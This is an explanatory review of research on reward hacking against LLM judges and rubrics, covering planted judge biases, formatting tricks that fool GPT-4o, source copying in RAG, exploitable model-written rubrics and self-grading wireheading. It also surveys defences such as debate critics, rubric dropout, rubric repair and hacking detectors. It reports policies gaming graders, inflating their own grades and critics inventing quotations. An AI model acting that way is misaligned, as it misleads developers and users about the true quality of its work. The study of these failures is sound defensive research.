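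The researchers tracked the average gap between the reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring answers that had the feature. The gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.2 means 40% of answers earn it. They counted exploitation as starting at the first step where both measures reached their thresholds. Because any choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and used the step that came up most often.

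They suspected that a policy finds a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tends to appear in good answers. To test this, they took the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and calculated

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

Suppose 20% of successful answers and 32% of unsuccessful answers contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are then 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the successful group and 32 to 68, or 0.47, in the unsuccessful group. Dividing 0.25 by 0.47 gives an odds ratio of 0.53. A ratio of 1 would mean that self-praise is equally common in both groups.

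| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | – | Never |
| HealthBench | Layout | – | Never |

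The policy quickly exploited features that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. It took hundreds of steps longer to exploit self-praise, which was more common in bad answers. This is probably because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including features that didn't contribute to its success. The policy exploited the features in much the same order when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

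Six runs with one small policy can't rule out other explanations, though. Lyu and colleagues found that which trick takes hold first depends on how often the policy produces it and how often the judge accepts it. In these runs, the second copy of the judge was there to reward each feature whenever it appeared, so differences in timing could come largely from how often the policy produced each one. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that the policy never exploited two of the biases because those features were too rare in those tasks.

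Once exploitation begins, how fast a trick spreads seems to depend on how hard it is for the model to produce. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words every time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the layout only 66% of the time. The layout also spread much more slowly than the other features.

A bias that takes a long time to find can still do the most damage. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With bonuses for certain words and blessing phrases, the score ended at 44.4 and 43.2, respectively. With the bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1, but a developer who stopped training at step 300 would have seen no sign of this bias.

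Blocking one trick may only lead the policy to exploit another. In four extra runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one of the 14 planted tricks, imitating a developer's patch. In all four, the policy switched to another trick. The researchers had predicted before training which trick it would switch to, and they were right in three of the runs.

A policy can also switch tricks without a patch. In another four runs, the policies first exploited a trick they produced often, although the judge accepted a rarer one more reliably. By step 300, three of the four had switched to the rarer one. GRPO compares each answer with others in its group, so a trick no longer gives an advantage once nearly every answer uses it, but a trick the judge accepts more often can still give one.

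### Wrong answers in a convincing layout

Planted biases are artificial, but a similar case happened by accident. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a project that trained each of four small models with four mixes of rewards, for 16 runs in all. In one run, Qwen3-4B learned only from factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset. GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one and marked it right or wrong.

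At around step 400, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

The model had not learned more facts. At the end of training, Su searched the responses to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions for the correct answers. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses right, but only 6.7% of all the responses contained the correct answer, compared with 8.0% before training. Of the responses GPT-4o marked right, 85% did not contain the correct answer. GPT-4o's high grade wasn't due to chance, since five regradings gave between 32% and 34%. Su doesn't explain why the judged accuracy was so much lower on this sample than the 95% seen during training.

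The model now wrote longer responses with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context", whose contents it often made up. To test whether layout alone affected the grades, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat other models' responses without changing the answers. The untrained model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when GPT-5 did the reformatting. The exploiting model gained 10 points on SimpleQA from GPT-4o's reformatting but lost 4 on HotpotQA, and GPT-5's reformatting lowered its judged accuracy slightly on both. Its own layout was probably already close to the kind the judge graded highly.

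This is good evidence that GPT-4o favours a structured layout, but the size of the effect is uncertain. GPT-4o and GPT-5 can answer many of the questions correctly, so either could have added a correct answer while reformatting a response. Su does not report checking whether the reformatted responses contained more correct answers.

Other judges have similar preferences. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik) tested five models and found that their largest bias was style, mostly a preference for headings, bullets and bold text over plain prose. The order of the answers had almost no effect. Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that a leading reward model often gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between the words.

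Su's case also shows that a judge can pass wrong responses even when it has a reference answer. GPT-4o had the correct answer in its prompt and still passed responses that did not contain it. Su later replaced the long grading prompt, which was full of examples and special cases, with a five-line instruction to check whether the two answers mean the same thing. The problem has not come back in many later runs. But the problem had appeared in only one of the first 16 runs, and Su changed the judge's temperature at the same time as the prompt, so the old prompt may not have been the cause.

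### Copying the source

Some tricks satisfy a criterion's wording while defeating its purpose. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search a set of documents and write an answer from the passages they find. Judges of these systems often grade faithfulness, meaning how well the passages support the answer's claims. An answer copied word for word from a passage is perfectly faithful, even if it doesn't address the question.

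Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained RAG systems on easily computed measures of word overlap that stand in for such criteria. The policies learned to copy, and on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, they stated the correct answer themselves only 21% of the time, compared with 51% for the starting models. Among 12 retrained policies, those that copied more were less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). The experiment shows that policies can learn to produce answers that a judge of faithfulness would rate highly, but it doesn't show how quickly training against an LLM judge would have led them to copy, because none of them were trained that way.

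Copying lowered accuracy when the copied passage replaced the answer. If a policy stated its answer first and then copied, the answer was still there, and the only harm was the extra text to read.

Copying also made the average scores less informative. RAGAS Faithfulness, an automatic judge, returned no score for 28 to 41% of answers from the policies that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7% of the starting models' answers to the same questions. The average leaves out unscored answers, so a developer who looked only at the average would not know how many were missing.

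Nagori also added a format penalty to discourage gaming, but it made the copying worse. The policies copied at a rate of 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 with only a separate cleaning step. The comparison used six matched pairs of runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A penalty that blocks some ways of raising the reward can make copying the easiest one that remains.

### Three ways to misapply a criterion

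Praise and bullet points have little to do with what a rubric asks for. In the medical and science training by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judges made mistakes about the criteria themselves. The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and all three panel models rejected it. They asked GPT-5.4 to describe what had gone wrong in each case, then grouped the descriptions. The examples below come from an imaginary rubric for cover letters:

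| Mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting a criterion that is only partly met | 36.0% | Names a past job and a result achieved in it | The job, with no result |
| Assuming content that isn't there | 34.6% | Explains why the applicant wants this job | Praise for the employer |
| Accepting a loose match on the topic | 29.4% | Describes experience of planning staff rotas | A mention of management experience |

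The most common mistake, at 32.9% of cases, was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. Splitting these criteria in two would probably prevent many of these mistakes.

The shares hardly changed during training, and they were similar for medicine and science and for the weak and strong judges. Training therefore seems to have produced more of the same kinds of mistakes rather than new kinds. However, GPT-5.4, one of the panel models that had rejected the credit, described every case, so some of the similarity could come from the way it describes mistakes.

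These mistakes are harder to notice than a lone bracket or a page of bullet points. A letter that names a job but no result is still a normal letter, and may be better than the previous draft, but the judge scores it higher than it deserves.

### Worse answers under correct grading

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked what happens when the judge applies the rubric well. They had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

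The panel also rated the answers on five qualities, each from 1 to 7, without using the rubric:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The likely cause is what the rubrics reward. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and 8.6% went to being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead.

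Consider a rubric for a person who takes medicine for high blood pressure and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. As in the real rubrics, about 90% of the points are for including something:

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can interfere with the medicine | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist | 2 | 0 | 2 |
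| Suggests heat and gentle movement | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contains no false claims | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **6** | **9** |

The short answer is two true sentences. The long answer covers everything but says that it is safe to take 8 grams of paracetamol a day, twice the usual maximum. The dangerous answer scores three points higher, even though the judge has made no mistakes.

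The real rewards worked in a similar way. During training, the answers went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, and from 51.6% of the other criteria to 49.6%. With the weights above, the first change adds about 13 points out of 100 to the reward and the second subtracts 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every criterion about correctness and restraint, it would have lost only about 4 points.

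Longer answers tend to contain more errors even if each claim is just as likely to be correct. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of having no errors, and an answer with 40 claims has a 13% chance. In the medical and science runs, answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, because they did not train a policy on rubrics with different weights to see whether the problem went away.

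A stronger judge helped here too. When the panel rated answers without a rubric, its overall quality ratings in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. But the panel preferred the original model's answers overall in all four runs.

These results also weaken one of the reassuring findings about the strong judge, that the policy's HealthBench score kept improving for most of that run. 76.1% of HealthBench's rubric weight rewards including something, so a policy that learns to include more will score higher whether or not a patient would be better off with its answers.

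Defenders of rubrics can object that the judges who rated the trained model worse were also LLMs, with their own biases. Conciseness scores fell most, and a judge that dislikes long answers might also mark them down on other criteria. Physicians might value the extra completeness more than these judges did. No human experts compared the two models' answers, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because a separate count of claims also showed more incorrect ones.

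According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), researchers at Meta had LLM judges compare AI-written sections of research papers with the sections that experts had published. The judges chose the AI-written version between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time. A judge with a standard rubric scored the AI-written version higher every time. The standard criteria were probably easy for a language model to meet.

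### Rubrics that demand an unsupported answer

A rubric can also reward the wrong thing outright. Many developers have a language model write the rubrics, because a training run needs thousands of them. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested such rubrics on 169 tasks where the honest response is to say that the evidence doesn't support an answer. Each task comes with a few documents and a question that presses for a firm conclusion.

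The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. Its instructions don't mention that the task might be impossible.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes the answer that it expects to score highest, honest or not.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 applies the rubric to this answer and to an honest one, without knowing which is which.
4. Another copy of Opus 5 checks the high-scoring attempt against a prepared list of claims that the evidence does and doesn't allow.

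The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer breaks the rules on that list and scores at least as high as the honest answer.

One task asks for the probability, as a single percentage, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients, so they give no basis for a number. The rubric, written by a Claude Sonnet model, treated the lack of trials as proof that the probability is zero. It gave 20 points for answering 0.0% on prevention and another 15 for expressing no uncertainty. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained why no figure was possible, scored 36.

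Across 150 of the tasks, the attacker exploited between 8% and 26% of rubrics, depending on which of 11 models had written them. Opus 5 wrote the most robust rubrics and GPT-5.4-mini the least robust. Stronger models generally did better, but no model's rubrics had an exploitation rate close to zero. Adding explicit safety guidance to the instructions did not solve the problem.

Qin and colleagues also tested rubrics based on the prepared lists, using 45 of the hardest tasks. The attacker exploited none of these rubrics, but on the same tasks it exploited at least 36% of the rubrics each model wrote. It is therefore possible to write a good rubric for an impossible question, but here the writer already knew that the question was impossible and why.

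The exact exploitation rates are uncertain because they depend on how the final check is set up. For one model's 45 rubrics, changing only that set-up moved the rate from 33.3% to 66.7% or 75.6%, with the same answers and scores. The tasks are also deliberate traps, and the attacker could read the rubric, which a policy in training usually can't. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that model-written rubrics have this flaw than of how often a policy would find it during RL.

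### Penalties for errors and length

The obvious reply is that a rubric can take points away for false claims and unnecessary length. The ibuprofen example shows what that would take. The long answer gains four points from its additions, so the criterion about false claims has to be worth more than four points for the short answer to win. The judge also has to notice the error. If the criterion is worth w points and the judge catches the error with probability q, the short answer has the higher expected score only when

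w × q > 4

The judge must catch the error more than 80% of the time if the penalty is five points, but only 50% of the time if it is eight. A heavier penalty can therefore make up for a less careful judge, as long as the judge doesn't often flag true claims. If it does, each extra claim becomes a risk, and a policy may learn to say as little as possible.

Policies do sometimes retreat in this way. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studied RAG systems whose reward was the share of sentences that the sources supported. The policies copied their sources, as Nagori's did. A penalty on copying made the model decline most questions. The usual KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. Giving credit for sentences the model had written itself worked better than either penalty, but two LLM judges who compared whole answers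 rated the resulting model only as good as the untrained one.

The most favourable evidence comes from customer support. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes an agent whose reward was built around

p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

where p is precision, which measures how well company records support the agent's claims, and c is coverage, which measures how much of a human operator's verified reply the answer includes. Because p multiplies everything, adding unsupported claims lowers the credit for the whole answer. An accurate answer that covers half of the reply earns 0.65. An answer that covers 90% of it, but with three claims in ten unsupported, earns about the same.

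After training, 8.6% of the agent's text answers contained hallucinations, the lowest rate of any version, and it also answered more often than the others. Training on filtered examples had also reduced hallucinations, but it led to fewer answers. A reward can therefore discourage errors without making a model answer less often. This result may depend on having company records to check claims against, which an essay grader usually lacks.

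Somebody has to foresee a fault before it can be penalised, whether the penalty is written into the rubric or added separately. Qin and colleagues learned this from an early task about vitamin D and mortality. Their list of forbidden claims included the claim that vitamin D reduces deaths but omitted the equally unsupported claim that it does not, so they had to rewrite the list to forbid both.

Length is easier to penalise because a program can measure it. *TIGER* (2026), which trains models to propose research ideas, deducts nothing for the first 2,000 characters, then gradually increases the deduction to a maximum of two points at 4,000. A penalty like this can stop answers from growing, but it doesn't make a policy choose sensibly what to leave out. In Goel and colleagues' training, the later research plans filled up with superfluous details despite a length penalty.

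## Changing the grading procedure

Because nobody can foresee every fault, some researchers want to change how the judge grades. They accept that models will exploit any fixed judge, but think an LLM judge can still be a useful target if its criteria keep changing or if an opponent argues against the writer. Others leave the judge as it is and try to work out when to stop optimising for its grade.

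### A critic that argues against the answer

In debate training, a critic attacks each answer before the judge decides. Kenton and colleagues tried this in the mathematics experiment that had produced reward hacking with the judge alone. They kept the same policy and the same weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. Training works like this:

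1. The policy reasons privately about a problem and writes a solution.
2. The same policy, with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six votes accept the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
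5. The training algorithm updates the policy in both roles, while the judge stays the same.

The judge no longer has to find every mistake alone, because the critic gets a higher reward for pointing mistakes out. The critic also improves along with the solver, so a solver that becomes more capable than the judge still faces an equally capable critic. After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer and drops the rest of the debate.

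| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 2.1 points, or about 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the true answers. With a critic, accuracy also levelled off near its peak instead of falling, and the judge's verdicts kept matching the true answers about as well as before. This stability matters more than two extra points to a developer who can't see when accuracy peaks. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver.

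The critic learned to sway the judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. When the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions both score zero, so the solver has nothing to learn from. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising critiques longer than a set limit (50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run), though the critic's private reasoning could be any length. They think debate training without such restrictions will probably lead to judge hacking.

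Even the short critiques disappointed the researchers. Many pointed out real gaps in a solution, but others relied on bold type and capital letters, or quibbled about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The researchers had instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, and it often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton only care about the solver's first answer, so they don't need the critic to be honest. But they worry that a word limit could stop the critic from explaining a subtle mistake, which the judge might then miss.

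Letting the solver write a rebuttal made no difference with the ordinary judge, but with the weakened judge it brought accuracy nearly up to the level that the ordinary judge reached with a critique alone. Two simpler changes failed. Showing the judge a pair of solutions to compare led to faster hacking than showing it one, and making the solver write in numbered steps lowered peak accuracy.

A critic seems to help only if it gives the judge new information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on programming contests and abstract puzzles, without training the debaters. Debate helped when the critic distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately than the judge did from the answer alone, although the critic's general ability may explain part of this. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, using a critic that was not trained alongside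 the solver worked no better than using none.

The evidence from other groups is mixed. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. The policy in that experiment could already solve most of its training problems, which may explain the difference. Mathematics is also a favourable test for debate, because a final answer is either right or wrong. A critic can always find something to object to in a cover letter, and there is no answer key to check whether the objection matters.

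### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) vary each rubric without rewriting it by removing a random share of its criteria at every training step and scoring the answers on the rest. Their rubrics had nearly 30 criteria on average, many of them generic, such as "well-organized". A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn points for such criteria on every prompt, whatever the content, but with dropout it earns them only on the steps where those criteria are kept.

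All 16 answers to a prompt face the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. If each criterion has a probability f of removal, an answer's lead over the average of its group behaves as follows:

average lead = (1 − f) × lead on the full rubric

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × sum of the squared leads on each criterion

Two answers can each lead by four points, one by winning all four on a single criterion and the other by winning one point on each of four criteria. When f is one half, both lead by two points on average. But the first answer's lead is either four points or zero, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Training tends to progress more slowly when the signal is noisy, so dropout should slow tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows broad improvements. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven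 mechanism. The same formulas imply that a trick still gains points on average, so dropout should delay hacking without preventing it.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the policy's answers to separate benchmark questions. These are its average scores over steps 400 to 600, when hacking was well under way:

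| Policy | Medicine, full rubric | 30% removed | 50% removed | Science, full rubric | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The medical gain came from the 4B policy with half of the criteria removed, but it disappeared in a second run, which scored 23.1, no better than with the full rubric. The science result for the 8B policy is more convincing because scores rose by more than six points at both dropout rates, but each figure comes from a single run.

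Dropout reduced the later decline more than it raised the peak. In science, the 8B policy trained with the full rubric peaked at 67.5 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. With half the rubric removed, it peaked at 69.8 and fell 16.4 points. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would therefore have produced a much better model than using dropout and training to step 600. The training judge still made many mistakes with dropout. At step 600, it passed and the reference judge failed 35% of all science criteria, compared with 43% without dropout.

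Removing 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly lower score than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Duplicate criteria cause a different problem. In one medical rubric, on a common elbow injury in small children, three criteria use different words to require the same statement, that older children rarely get it. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight, so a trick that satisfies them usually still raises the score. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block. This raised scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout, but the 2.8-point gain is measured against the disappointing second run.

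### Adding criteria when new faults appear

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) describes a method that adds new criteria to the rubric during training, which dropout cannot do. At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version. It lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the important ones into new criteria with their own weights. Eight comparisons per prompt produce about eight new criteria.

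Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds an irrelevant detail about what dissolves in acid. Another adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is false because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Both get full marks. Rezaei and colleagues describe the first addition as padding and the second as a merit, and a comparison of the answers could lead to the same judgement. A new criterion can therefore reward an error if the model that writes it fails to detect it.

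Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the direction of training is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. That is a good reason to add missing criteria, but the proof assumes that the judge applies every criterion correctly and that the criteria already in the rubric are the right ones.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

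| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed, written by humans | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus general requirements for every prompt | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus criteria from comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

On AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of another model, the new criteria raised the win rate by 8.6 points over the fixed rubric. The gain was only 2.4 points after adjusting for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it. On GPQA-Diamond, the science test with an answer key, accuracy was 36.2% with the fixed rubric and 38.1% with the new criteria, a difference of about four questions. These improvements are modest, and neither benchmark directly measures whether the policy exploited its judge less.

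Similar methods differ mainly in where the new criteria come from. In *CARE* (2026), they come from comparing all of the policy's answers to the same prompt. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a second model to write the rubrics while the policy learns, so that the criteria continue to separate better answers from worse ones.

A developer can also look for gaps before training starts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, repair a rubric by attacking it:

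1. A model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A judge applies the rubric, to check that the response gets full marks.
3. A second judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer model finds the other criteria intact.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the response gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location, but a response that put Paris on the wrong river would presumably still pass.

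The repaired rubrics ranked the better of two responses higher 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing the bad response in full.

The benefits in training were smaller. Three small policies trained on the repaired rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons, sometimes by less than a point. Their lead held up after adjustments for length and style, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues call indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They also warn that the second judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. In the main experiments, one model served as attacker, repairer and second judge, so a defect it couldn't recognise would have gone unnoticed.

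### Separating the grade from the writer

A writer that controls its own grade can raise it without fooling a judge. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, deciding whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news story in one sentence. In one condition, the model's own grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure, which for summaries was word overlap with a reference summary.

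When a model's reward is the grade it gives itself, its best strategy is to cheat by always awarding full marks. If honest work earns at most r < 1, cheating earns at least 1 − r more every time. Llama learned to do this. On summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its score on the outside measure stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for a model trained on that measure. Mistral also inflated its grades for arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn the task and cheat at the same time.

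Separating the grade from the reward reduced grade inflation but did not eliminate it. On summaries, the self-grade exceeded the outside score by 0.92 when it set the reward and by about 0.55 when it did not. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the outside score, which is low for good summaries that use different words. Almost no inflation remained on arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear.

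Using a separate judge removes only the crudest form of cheating, because a policy can still exploit that judge through the text alone. Africa and Ting add that a separate judge may not be enough for more capable models, which could inflate their grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether a developer releases them.

### Knowing when to stop

A reliable signal to stop could preserve most of a policy's early gains, but the training judge doesn't provide one. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, its score was highest at or near the end, even where the reference panel's score had peaked much earlier.

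They propose a signal called the self-internalisation gap, which needs no judge at all. The idea is to check how closely the policy's ordinary writing resembles what it writes with the rubric in front of it:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate how probable each answer is for the same policy, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without.
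3. Average the difference over all the answers.

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

If the typical token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 40% without it, the gap is log 0.4 − log 0.5, or about −0.22. As the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it, the gap moves towards zero. If the policy starts to exploit the judge's mistakes instead, the answers it writes without the rubric should stop getting closer to the ones it writes with it, and the gap should level off or widen.

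This happened with the weak judge. Across the four runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. The timing is more useful than the correlation, because any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will correlate highly. An error of 100 steps can still matter, since the policy trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200.

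The gap also can't reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have seen no reason to stop. Yet when the panel judged medical answers without the rubric, it preferred the original model's.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for reward hacking in the training logs. It can read the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics, but nothing that would reveal which bias the researchers planted in the judge. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses the shortcut, measures how often it appears, and narrows down the training step at which it took hold. It raises an alarm only if a guess survives the checks.

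The researchers tested it on the six runs in which a policy had exploited a planted bias. The best version detected all six, and its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Four estimates fell within the range the researchers considered reasonable, and the other two were five and six steps early. Most of the error came from the run with the layout bias, where the trick spread slowly. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, probably because a single answer full of self-praise or blessings can look normal until someone compares it with earlier ones.

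These results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm, because the comparison left out the two runs in which no exploitation occurred. Each run also had only one planted bias, which is easier to spot than a mixture of natural ones. The agent only finds the problem, so the developer still has to go back to an earlier version of the policy or fix the judge.

### Ten rounds on one letter

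None of these experiments involved a person using an LLM judge to revise one text, so we can only infer how far their results apply to somebody who puts a cover letter through ten rounds of editing. Without training, the model writing the letter can't develop a trick over hundreds of steps, but it also can't learn to write better letters, and a critic model can't learn to find better objections.

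Repairing the rubric is probably the method that carries over best to the applicant's case. Before the first round, the applicant could ask a model to write a bad letter that meets every criterion. The *Rubric Armor* results suggest asking for the letter itself, not just a list of possible weaknesses. If the bad letter includes an invented job and still gets full marks, the rubric needs a criterion that every fact must come from the CV. During the loop, the applicant could compare the newest version with the first and look for changes the rubric doesn't cover. A person who knows the facts can then decide whether each change is an improvement, which avoids the limewater mistake. Whenever the rubric changes, the judge has to grade the older versions again, or the scores won't be comparable.

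A critic is easy to add, but its benefit is less certain. An untrained critic did not help in the preliminary mathematics experiments, and a critic with no more information than the judge may add little. It would make sense to give the critic the CV, limit its response to about 100 words, and require it to quote the sentence it objects to, so that the applicant can check for invented quotations. The judge should probably not assume that an objection is serious because it is forceful.

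Random dropout looks like a poor fit for a ten-round editing loop. It works by making a trick less reliable over hundreds of training steps, and in ten rounds it would mostly add noise to already noisy scores. It also needs a long rubric, and many essay rubrics have only four or five items. It would be simpler to hide a few criteria from the writer throughout the loop and use them only to grade the first and last versions. If the score rises on the visible criteria but not on the hidden ones, the writer has probably been tailoring the essay to the visible criteria. None of these studies tested this method.

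Separating the judge from the writer is easy in an edit loop, because a fresh judge requires only one extra request. This removes their shared history, but not the model's own biases.

The self-internalisation gap isn't useful here because it tracks a policy that is learning. But a person can use the log-reading agent's method, since there are only ten letters to read. An applicant who keeps every version can compare the first, fifth and tenth, looking for phrases that keep multiplying or facts that have disappeared. If the fifth letter is the best, it is the one to send, even if the tenth has the highest score.
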